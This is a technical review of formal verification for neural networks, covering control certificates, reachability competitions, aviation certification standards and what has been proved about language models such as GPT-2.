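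ESBMC's history suggests that benchmarks with known answers are worth the trouble. Its 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers on this collection because of a bug in an unrelated algorithm, and its developers discovered the bug only after the first NeuroCodeBench came out. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers. Progress since then has been uneven. ESBMC gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones in 2025, then 114 correct and none wrong in 2026.

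### Languages for specifications

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages in which people write specifications. Their main example is the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification format. It had no formally defined grammar or meaning, so nobody could prove that a verifier interpreted a specification correctly. It could refer to only one network at a time. A local robustness property, which takes one line of mathematics, took a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB because the format could not refer to a whole image at once.

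They also describe an "embedding gap" between the things people want to reason about and the numbers a network receives. Suppose an input represents a switch that is either off (0) or on (1). Specifications often allow every value from 0 to 1, because verification becomes much slower as the number of individually listed values grows. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to any position of the switch.

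*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) addresses several of these faults. The new version has a precise grammar and meaning, formalised in the proof assistant Agda. Anyone writing a specification must state the number type of every input and output. They may choose "real", which explicitly permits a verifier to ignore rounding, with the acknowledged risk that its answer may be unsound for the network as it runs.

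VNN-LIB 2.0 can also describe several networks at once, such as a network before and after retraining. A verifier can then try to prove that the two give similar outputs over a region of inputs, which may be easier than verifying every property of the new network again. Every main-track benchmark in 2026 had a version in the new format, although tools could use the old one instead.

Even with a better specification language, users still have to decide which inputs to specify. Ideally a specification would cover exactly the inputs that the network will encounter in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. The usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples.

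## Neural controllers of physical systems: certificates of stability and safety

Most problems in the 2026 verification competition are open loop, but a network that controls a machine works in a closed loop, as ACAS Xu does. Bak and Tran's backward search for collisions is impractical for machines with many variables because the number of rounded states grows too fast.

Researchers have two more general methods. Reachability analysis calculates all the states a system could reach within a limited time. A safety certificate is a function whose checkable properties imply that the system stays stable or safe, usually with no time limit. A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as its position and speed, and the state dimension is the length of that list.

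### Computing reachable sets

Suppose a system has one state, x, its distance from a target. In each step a small network outputs a correction u:

x_next = x + u

u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x)

The network always returns −0.5x, so x halves at every step. Nobody can work out a larger network's behaviour by inspection, so a tool has to bound its output.

Let x start anywhere between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the limits puts x_next between −1.5 and 1.5. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic again ignores that both terms depend on the same x, and the next step starts from the computed range, so the error compounds:

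| Step | True range of x | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.375 |

After three steps, the computed range is 27 times too wide. Linear relaxation gives a much tighter bound. With well-chosen slopes, it gives u ≤ 0.25 − 0.75x, so x + u ≤ 0.25 + 0.25x ≤ 0.5, which is the exact bound in this example.

With larger networks and nonlinear motion, some error remains at each step. This does little harm if the system shrinks differences quickly. If every computed range is 10% too wide, a system that halves x multiplies the computed range by 0.55 per step. But a machine that the controller corrects many times a second may shrink differences by only 1% per step. The computed range then grows by a factor of 1.089 per step, or about 70-fold in 50 steps. Tools can counter this by cutting the set of starting states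 into smaller boxes, which have tighter bounds, but halving each side of a 12-dimensional box produces 4,096 boxes.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems, and one of its categories covers neural controllers. In 2026 four tools took part in that category: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. All of them compute reachable sets. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results for its twelve benchmarks:

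| Benchmark | State dimension | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | Proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | Stay within limits for 20 s, or reach a target region within 5 s | Proved |
| Simplified car ("unicycle") | 4 | Reach a target region within 10 s | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | Avoid a near collision for 10 s | Proved for some starting climb rates, refuted for others |
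| Single pendulum | 2 | Keep the angle within limits from 0.5 to 1 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | Stay within limits for up to 1 s | One proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | Stay within limits for 2 s | Refuted |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | Avoid an unsafe region for 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Settle at a given height within 5 s | Proved |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | Avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s | Proved |
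| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | Unsolved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Be upright and centred from 8 to 10 s | Proved only for a smaller set of starting states |

Ten of the twelve were therefore settled by at least one tool, although one of these, the collision-avoidance benchmark, was simplified. In that benchmark the pilot may respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations. The tools used a fixed rule to choose one, such as always taking the middle value, so their proofs do not cover a pilot who varies the response.

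The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the network runs 500 times in 10 seconds. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting range to 40% in each of the four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. In the docking benchmark, simulations looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". The organisers attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is nonlinear. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

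Even the solved benchmarks took some effort. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, but CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach verified it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. In the navigation benchmark, training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single points made it faster to verify. CORA took about 2 seconds to verify that controller and almost 7 minutes to verify the one trained on single points.

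None of these controllers has more than a thousand neurons. The organisers reused the benchmarks from 2025, and the list of solved and unsolved problems hardly changed. The main progress was in speed; JuliaReach cut its time on one double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. In the same year, verifiers proved narrow properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, so network size is probably not the main obstacle here. The repeated interaction between the network and the machine seems to matter more.

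### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Certificates avoid the build-up of errors because the verifier examines only one step, though it has to do so for every state in a region. The best-known certificate is the Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number, much like an amount of energy. Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the controller is running, and let x* be the target state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the conditions on a Lyapunov function V:

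V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region

V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x in the region except x*

If both conditions hold, a system that starts close enough to x* converges to it. A system that starts farther away could move outside the region, where the conditions no longer apply. To rule this out, one looks for a level c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside the region. Since V keeps decreasing, a system that starts in this smaller set cannot leave it.

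In the example above, g(x) = 0.5x. If V(x) = x², then V(g(x)) = 0.25x², which is less than x² for every x except 0. This inequality proves convergence from any starting point over infinitely many steps, whereas the computed intervals became useless after one step.

Barrier functions prove that a system never enters an unsafe region, whether or not it ever settles down. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, define them with three thresholds, γ ≤ δ < η. In the simplest version the conditions on a barrier function B are:

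B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state

B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state

if B(x) ≤ δ, then B(g(x)) ≤ δ

Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and every state 2 or more away from the target is unsafe. All three conditions hold with B(x) = x², γ = δ = 1 and η = 4. B starts at 1 or less and stays there, so it never reaches 4. By a standard theorem, every safe system has a barrier function, but finding one is hard.

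The bound propagation and case splitting used on image classifiers can also check a candidate V. Li and colleagues treat the controller, the equations of motion and V as one formula, and use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that V(x) − V(g(x)) stays above zero. For x between 0.5 and 1 in the example, V(x) is at least 0.25 and V(g(x)) is at most 0.25, so interval bounds only show that the difference is at least 0. Splitting at 0.75 gives lower bounds of 0.11 and 0.31 on the two halves, which proves that the difference is positive. Splitting doesn't help in the box that contains 0, because the difference at 0 is exactly zero. Verifiers therefore allow a small tolerance around the target, so the check alone shows that the system gets very close to the target, but not that it converges to it exactly.

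### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

There is no general method for writing V or B by hand for nonlinear systems, so many researchers now train a neural network to serve as the function. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) presents a tool that alternates between two programs, a learner and a solver. The learner fits a candidate function to sampled states. The solver then either proves that the candidate meets the conditions or returns a state that violates them. The learner adds that state to its examples and fits a new candidate.

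Two state variables are enough to follow one round:

x_next = 0.5x + y

y_next = 0.5y

The learner proposes V = x² + y². The solver returns the state (0, 1), where V is 1. The next state is (1, 0.5), where V is 1.25, so V has risen. The learner gives y more weight and proposes V = x² + 2y². At (0, 1) this falls from 2 to 1.5. The solver now has to consider all states, and finds that V falls by

0.75x² − xy + 0.5y² = 0.75(x − ⅔y)² + ⅙y²

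This is positive everywhere except at (0, 0), so the solver accepts the function. The learner does not need to be reliable, because the solver checks every function before accepting it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier as unintuitive, but reports that it works on a surprising variety of problems.

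The learner can also train the controller together with the certificate, as *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does for systems with known equations. Checking the certificate still takes the most computation. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verifies certificates for six systems on graphics processors, but reports that the computation needed for branch and bound grows rapidly with the state dimension.

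Two VNN-COMP benchmarks show what current verifiers can do with learned certificates. The first, cersyve, has 12 barrier-like certificates for control tasks with two to six state dimensions. The property must hold throughout a bounded state space, not just near a few examples. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. SuperSimple, which does not split cases, found the six counterexamples but proved none of the rest. The benchmark includes both first attempts and fine-tuned versions, which may explain the even split.

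The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state dimensions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of its 80 properties and refuted the other 12. No other tool proved any, although the combined network has only 275 parameters.

### Thousands of dimensions, for monotone systems

In November 2026 Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 states and a traffic network with 1,000. These are far larger than anything in the competitions, but the method requires the system to be monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable in the next state. The rule x_next = 0.5x is monotone, but x_next = −0.5x, which overshoots the target every time, is not, because raising x lowers x_next.

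In a monotone system, the highest values that can follow from a box of states come from the corner where every variable is largest. Simulating that corner is enough to find the upper limits, even though a box in 1,000 dimensions has 2^1000 corners. Only these limits matter if the unsafe set is "upper-closed", meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. For example, adding cars to a traffic jam does not clear it. Alavi and colleagues proved that a monotone system with such an unsafe set is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier function. They search for one by training a network that is monotone by design. Under mild assumptions about how the state space is divided, the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the dimension.

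They argue that the restriction is less severe than it looks, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the reachable sets that tools compute from such embeddings are generally larger than the true ones. immrax uses such embeddings, and its ARCH-COMP results covered only five of the twelve benchmarks.

### The equations behind the proof

These results assume that the equations of motion and the limits on any disturbance are given. Alavi and colleagues do not need the equations, but they need to know in advance that the system is monotone and to have a simulator that returns the correct next state.

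The equations in the benchmarks are simple. The ARCH-COMP airplane has a mass of 1 in a gravity of 1, and its controller sets the forces on it directly, with no separate model of the air. LSNC-ReLU replaces the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, so the 68 proofs apply to a quadrotor that flies as this network predicts. A modelling choice can also reverse a result. Three tools proved the single-pendulum property for a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. immrax can only model a controller that responds continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the property.

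Engineers can reply that a model does not have to be exact if it includes bounds on its own error. In the running example this means adding an unknown push w, with |w| ≤ d:

x_next = 0.5x + w

The function V = x² now falls only while |x| is greater than 2d. With d = 0.1, the theorem no longer guarantees that x converges to the target, only that it ends up within about 0.2 of it. Doubling d doubles this distance. The barrier proof still holds for any d below 1. Above 1, a steady push in one direction drives x past 2, so the property is false and no proof exists. The proof has to cover the worst sequence of pushes, even though in practice they might mostly cancel out. Choosing a large d to be safe therefore gives a weak theorem or none, while choosing too small a d gives a theorem that may not apply to the real machine.

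Some uncertainty costs very little. Suppose the correction has an unknown strength b, so that x_next = x − 0.5bx. V still falls for every b between 0 and 4, and a single proof covers an actuator that is much weaker or almost four times stronger than intended. But the designer has to know what kind of error to allow for. If the measurements arrive three steps late, the rule becomes

x_next = x − 0.5·(the value of x three steps earlier)

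Starting from a steady x = 1, the system now swings to −1.25, then to 1.5, and the swings keep growing. No fixed limit on w covers the error caused by the delay, because that error grows with x.

The benchmarks include little uncertainty of either kind. Among the ARCH-COMP problems, only the simplified car has an explicit disturbance, an error of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration. JuliaReach modelled this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that varies during the run.

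Data can help set the limits. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) first estimates unknown equations from measurements and then verifies a controller for the estimate. It describes earlier work that bounded the estimation error with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If the model's error is small at the measured states and cannot change quickly, it is also small between them, provided the measurements are closely spaced. Measuring at ten values per variable takes a million measurements for six variables and a trillion for twelve. The Lipschitz constant is also an assumption, and the measurements do not cover later changes to the machine or its controller.

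### What holds up neural controllers at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has studied neural networks for steering particle beams, aligning equipment in the Large Hadron Collider and controlling a cooling tower. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods for verifying such controllers and the obstacles to using them.

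Much of the difficulty lies in specifying the requirements, before anyone runs a verifier. A process engineer may want the temperature to stabilise around 30°C, while a safety engineer requires that it never exceed 60°C. A Lyapunov function would suit the first requirement and a barrier function the second, but someone has to write both requirements as exact formulas. Control engineers, safety engineers and experts in formal methods use different terms, and Fink and colleagues report that this commonly leads to misunderstandings. They recommend that the three groups refine each requirement in turn, and they expect this to take several rounds. Eventually, they would like tools that control and safety engineers can use without a specialist in formal methods.

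They also found no method that covers every need. Reachability analysis usually handles only a limited number of steps. Lyapunov and barrier functions have no such limit, but constructing valid ones for large nonlinear networks is still a research problem. General-purpose model checkers, which explore a program's possible states, could examine the final control code, but in CERN's experience they can't handle large or deep networks. Open-loop questions are much easier. For the cooling tower, an earlier CERN project verified properties of the network such as whether some input produces a fan speed in a given range, but these properties don't establish how the temperature changes over an afternoon.

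Safety standards are a further obstacle. IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industry, does not cover neural networks. A few newer documents do, including one for road vehicles, and they recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. CERN has yet to apply them to its own neural network projects.

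## Regulatory approval in aviation: what authorities accept as evidence for a neural network

Aviation has the same difficulty as CERN, because its main software standard was not written for neural networks. To approve a product, an authority also wants evidence about how people specified, built and checked it. A mathematical proof from a verifier is only one kind of evidence it may accept.

### How conventional airborne software gets approved

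The central document is DO-178C, published in 2011 and known in Europe as ED-12C. It grades software by the worst consequence of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety), and requires more evidence at the higher levels. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them until a programmer can code from them, and then write the code. They also keep records that trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

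Structural coverage checks the tests that developers derived from the requirements by measuring which parts of the code those tests exercise. At level C the tests must reach every statement. At level B they must also make every decision, such as "if speed > 100", come out both true and false. At level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can affect the outcome on its own. Code that no test reaches suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

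DO-333, a supplement from the same year, lets developers submit formal proofs as part of the evidence. In a slide presentation, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace (2019) answers "maybe" to whether formal methods satisfy certification objectives and expects them to replace some testing but not all. That expectation seems right. The 2009 proof about seL4, for example, assumed a correct compiler and processor, and tests on the real hardware are a way to check such assumptions.

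### Where the links break

Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that neither a neural network's neurons and weights nor its individual lines of code represent design choices that anyone can trace to a requirement. Cofer adds that structural coverage is useless for neural networks because full coverage is too easy to reach.

The three-unit network g from the first section shows how easy it is to reach full coverage. A program can compute all its ReLUs with one shared decision, "if z is negative, return 0". Two of Bollig's test inputs, (3, 2) and (4, 9), are enough to make that condition both true and false, which is full coverage even at level A. Neither input reveals that g returns 107.9 for (100, 0). A stricter rule might treat each unit as a separate decision and require an input that switches the second unit off. The input (12,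 1) does so, but g returns 12.06 for it, which looks harmless.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) makes a related argument about traceability. It quotes a report by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the Swiss company Daedalean that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper's other objection, that a model may give different outputs for identical inputs, applies to chatbots that choose words at random but not to networks like those for ACAS Xu, which return the same answer every time, apart from rounding. Traceability is still a problem for these networks because training only reduces the average error on examples, and no requirement determines any particular weight.

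The industry has responded with a new standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which divides development into two halves. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the first half covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the target hardware. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies the scheme to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The first half produces a model description containing the network's architecture and trained weights. Requirements for the learned component and its data processing then become high-level requirements under DO-178C.

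From that point tracing works again, because the code has a stated purpose: to carry out the recorded arithmetic. But a program that faithfully computes g would pass. The evidence that the arithmetic itself is acceptable has to come from the first half, where Cofer lists three properties:

| Property | What the developer has to examine |
|---|---|
| Generalisation | Responses to new inputs that lie between the training examples |
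| Stability | Responses to small changes around the training examples |
| Robustness | Responses near the boundary of the permitted conditions |

"Stability" in this sense is close to what earlier sections called local robustness, and has nothing to do with Lyapunov functions.

### ForMuLA: formal methods on a maintenance network

In April 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published the results of ForMuLA, a joint research project on using formal methods for this kind of evidence. The project did not approve a product. It used the example of a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. EASA notes that the output is used for maintenance on the ground. The network therefore had no direct control over an aircraft.

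Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how such a verification works. Let c be a recorded set of sensor readings and f(c) the predicted life. Stability then has roughly this form:

{ |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ δ for some chosen readings, the others unchanged }

r ← f(x)

{ |r − f(c)| ≤ ε }

Monotonicity means that the prediction moves in the right direction. If a vibration reading that indicates wear goes up, for instance, the predicted life should not:

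{ x equals c, except that the vibration reading is higher by at most s }

r ← f(x)

{ r ≤ f(c) }

Engineers want both properties to hold around every possible c. To make the problem manageable for existing verifiers, Kirov and colleagues checked them only around the points in a test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes bound propagation, with simulations that search for counterexamples. Abstract interpretation can prove a property and simulations can refute it, but if neither succeeds, the property remains undecided.

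Checking only at test points weakens the result in two ways. It does not cover readings far from every test point. A local monotonicity check of this form also compares each prediction only with f(c), the prediction at the test point c, and not with predictions at neighbouring readings. Suppose the network predicts 500 hours of remaining life at a test point with a vibration reading of 20, 400 hours at 22 and 450 hours at 24. The check passes because both later predictions are below 500, even though the predicted life rises between 22 and 24 as the bearing gets worse. Kirov and colleagues did not bound the error that the reduction to local properties introduces, and left this to future work.

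Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the estimator as a public test problem in *Benchmark*, and VNN-COMP still uses it. Ladner and colleagues report that its stability properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in between 2 and 16 readings, and its monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5% to 20%. Other properties require the predicted life to fall in an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges. α,β-CROWN settled all of these problems in 2026, so scale is no longer the obstacle for networks of this size. But even the smallest network takes 400 readings, so a stability proof covers changes to at most 4% of them.

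Much of the evidence still has to come from data. The ForMuLA team assessed data quality with statistical methods, according to Cofer. None of the properties establishes that a bearing with a predicted life of 200 hours will last that long, and only a comparison with real bearings can show that. EASA concluded that formal methods can help to meet several of its certification objectives but that the tools need further development for larger models, and it recommended no particular tool. The agency planned to use the results in MLEAP, a research project it had launched in May 2022. According to EASA, MLEAP assessed methods for showing that data are representative, that a model generalises and that it is robust.

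Cofer suggests starting with networks that are either non-critical or simple. At level D, where a failure has only minor effects, DO-178C already treats software largely as a black box to be tested against its requirements, so a network could qualify with a little extra documentation. At higher levels, up to A, Cofer would allow only networks with a few scalar inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. Developers would have to justify that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense data. One option is to round the inputs, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu. Cofer classes camera-based landing as both critical and complex, and says that complex networks cannot yet meet these objectives.

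### The operational design domain

Since no proof or test covers every situation, aviation authorities approve a system only for a written list of operating conditions, called its operational design domain. Developers also use this list to decide which training and test data they need. EASA (2026), in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, calls for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for and how they will detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes processes for writing two such lists, one for the whole system and one for its learned part.

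This means the designers need not make the network behave well in every unfamiliar situation, provided that something detects the departure and hands control to a pilot or a conventional system. For the bearing estimator, a few lines of ordinary code can compare each reading with its permitted range. But a new lubricant might change how much wear a given vibration level indicates while leaving every reading in range. As with the longer gripper on the robot arm, a monitor can look for this change only if the list mentions it.

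Operating conditions are much harder to list for a landing aid that uses a camera. EASA and Daedalean used visual landing guidance as the example in their first joint project and visual detection of other aircraft in their second, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*. A list for such a system might cover the runway's width and surface, the distance and angle of approach, the time of day, visibility and rain. Ten factors with five settings each give 9,765,625 combinations. The list could still omit tyre marks over the runway numbers, snow ploughed into stripes, low sun on wet asphalt or a parallel road that resembles a runway, because people can add only the conditions they think of. Restricting the system to named airports in clear, dry daylight makes the list more nearly complete but the system less useful. Even then, dirt on the lens can produce a picture unlike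 any in the training data.

The monitor has a similar problem. Weather instruments can measure poor visibility, but no instrument detects that a runway looks unusual. A monitor for unusual runways has to assess the image itself, which usually requires another statistical component that needs its own evidence. Its designers can test it only on the kinds of novelty they have thought of. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes anticipating how novelty may enter the operational domain as a key challenge for systems in open worlds.

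Cofer asks whether developers could measure coverage by scenarios instead of pixels. They would describe scenes in a scripting language, render them as labelled pictures and check which scenarios the data include. This would reveal gaps in the data, but only those the language can express. Engineers would still have to judge whether the list of scenarios is complete.

One way around this is to monitor the consequences of the network's decisions. In a collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, a conventional component predicted where the network's plan would take the aircraft and could switch to a backup planner. The trials included a deliberately defective network. Such a monitor needs trustworthy measurements of the danger, in this case the other aircraft's position, but no list of strange inputs. A monitor for a landing aid would need the runway's position, which is what the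 network is meant to determine. A second source, such as satellite navigation, could supply that position, but only where the source is accurate enough.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA has made much progress towards written rules for learned systems, but the main texts are still proposals. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These specifications are generic. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to add them to the regulations for each branch of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025).

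Alongside the rulemaking, EASA publishes guidance in a concept paper. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue for comment by 12 August. It would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and operations where a human may not be present.

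The joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee behind ED-324 dates from 2019 and includes members from industry, authorities and universities. It opened a draft for comment in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's list of deliverables shows the standard as a draft with the same target date. Regulators are expected to recognise it as a means of compliance, so a developer who follows it would satisfy the corresponding rules. The committee has also worked on formal methods, which Cofer and Steve Beland of Boeing discuss in EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* video series.

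In its July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours working within existing aviation rules, starting with low-risk uses and drawing on industry standards. The FAA also treats assuring "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, as a different problem from assuring "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation.

Existing practice suits only networks that stay fixed after approval. The National Academies note that most safety standards require the manufacturer to control versions, and to test and re-certify a system when it changes. A network that retrained every night would need re-certifying 365 times a year. A proof that the old and new versions agree throughout the operational design domain might shorten each round, but requiring that agreement would limit how much the system could learn. Controllers that adapt during a flight,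 such as those NASA has tried on research aircraft, change too quickly for any such procedure.

Reinforcement learning is a separate issue from learning in service, because developers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval. EUROCAE still plans a report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324, with a target date of June 2027.

### The National Academies study

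The 2025 National Academies study covers cars, medical devices and industrial robots as well as aircraft. Its central finding is that using learned components safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline. Machine-learning researchers would have to consider the whole system, and safety engineers would have to accept that training data act as a component's specification. Learning theory has traditionally assumed that the data keep the same statistical pattern. According to the study, methods built on this assumption break down when the pattern changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

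To encourage better methods, the study proposes public datasets divided into scenarios, each with an estimate of how much harm a failure would cause. A developer would have to keep the risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a set limit across a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs. A landing aid could not score well by working only in sunshine if the range included frequent fog. This accounts for known scenarios occurring more or less often than expected, but a scenario missing from the dataset has no harm estimate and is left out of the risk calculation.

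Based on the 2023 competition and its small image datasets, the study judges current verification methods to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. The gap in size has since narrowed for specially designed networks such as Hu and colleagues' image classifiers. The study also argues that changes such as different weather often cannot be described by simple image perturbations and may matter more for safety than small pixel changes. This criticism is less outdated than the first. The study recommends research on generative models that learn what such changes look like, so that a verifier can work with the learned description.

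The study finds that government guidance on AI has made progress but cannot by itself meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. It recommends that manufacturers demonstrate or prove that a system is safe enough before broad use, instead of leaving authorities to investigate after accidents. Aviation is closer to this approach than road transport, because the FAA generally gets involved early in development, while the US road-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. For large language models and other foundation models, however, existing verification methods cannot feasibly be scaled far enough to give meaningful safety guarantees, according to the study.

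## Language models: what has been proved and what has not

Language models are hard to verify partly because of their scale, but text would make verification hard even on a much faster computer. So far, researchers have proved properties of small text classifiers, toy models and separate parts of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. For larger models, they can bound how likely certain answers are, one prompt at a time.

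### Why the methods for images do not carry over

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Slightly brightening a pixel still produces an image, but slightly altering an embedding usually produces numbers that match no token. The real alternatives to a token are other whole tokens, and there are too many combinations to try, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of length 20. Changing one token can also reverse the meaning, as when "safe" becomes "unsafe". Adding "please" barely affects the meaning, but it changes the length of the input, which puts the new input outside any box around the original.

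The arithmetic is also harder, because language models multiply uncertain values by each other, while the networks in earlier sections mostly multiplied them by fixed weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from others. The model uses the input to compute a list of numbers called a query for the receiving token and another list, called a key, for each token it may draw on. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. To see why this is harder to bound, suppose q = 1 + a and k = 1 − a, where a is unknown and lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts q and k between 0 and 2, and their product between 0 and 4, but the product is 1 − a², which never exceeds 1.

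Some verifiers, including the one in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), use zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, such as 1 + a, so it preserves the connection between q and k. But multiplying q by k can produce terms such as a², which do not fit this form. The verifier has to enclose them in another zonotope, and loses precision at every such product.

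A language model also runs once for each token it produces, so an answer of 128 tokens takes 128 runs. The model adds each token to its input for the next run, which makes this a closed loop like those of the neural controllers. A tiny change in the scores may replace one token with another and change the rest of the answer. Most systems also pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt has many possible answers.

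Finally, no formula defines "harmless" or "true". Researchers verifying image classifiers avoided having to define a cat by requiring only that small changes to an image not change its label. A similar requirement for a chatbot would miss most of what people care about, since a model that gives the same false answer to every rewording of a question would satisfy it.

### Boxes around sentences

safeNLP, the sentence benchmark from the verification competition, avoids most of these difficulties by leaving the language model out. Its designers turned each sentence into 30 numbers and trained a classifier with about 4,000 parameters on the results. The verifier has to prove that the class stays the same throughout a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN settled every problem, more often with a counterexample than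 with a proof.

These results are exact for boxes of numbers, but their meaning for sentences is less clear. Suppose each sentence were represented by only two numbers, and two rewordings landed at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest upright box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may belong to sentences with another meaning or to no sentence. In 30 dimensions, a box has more than a billion corners. A counterexample near one of them shows that the classifier changes its answer there, but perhaps no text a user could type maps to that point. A rewording that nobody collected may also fall outside the box and get a different class despite the proof.

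This is the embedding gap again, but it is harder to handle than with the on-off switch, because the switch's possible positions are known. *NLP verification* (2025) proposes ways to measure the gap and suggests regions that follow the rewordings more closely. In the two-number example, a narrow box tilted along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would leave out the two doubtful corners. Tighter regions should produce fewer meaningless counterexamples, but a new rewording is also more likely to fall outside them.

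### Proofs about parts of GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and many of its proofs concern the model's attention rather than its answers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which compute their attention weights separately. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that respond to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name, let every number in the embeddings vary by up to ε, and tried to prove that the token with the largest attention weight stayed the same. With ε = 0.0005, they succeeded for all 60 sentences on one head and only one on the other. On the unaltered sentences, the two heads had behaved as described in 60 and 36 cases, so checking only those sentences would greatly understate the difference between the heads.

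Their method keeps terms like a² instead of enclosing them. It can also use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first weight lies between 0.45 and 0.7, the second between 0.2 and 0.5, and the third between 0.15 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges would allow the second weight to exceed the first. But the first and third add up to at least 0.6, so the second is at most 0.4, which is always less than the first weight's minimum of 0.45.

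The largest permitted change, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002, is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, by Zhang and colleagues' calibration. A box of that size around the original sentence contains no other text, so the proof does not cover any rewording.

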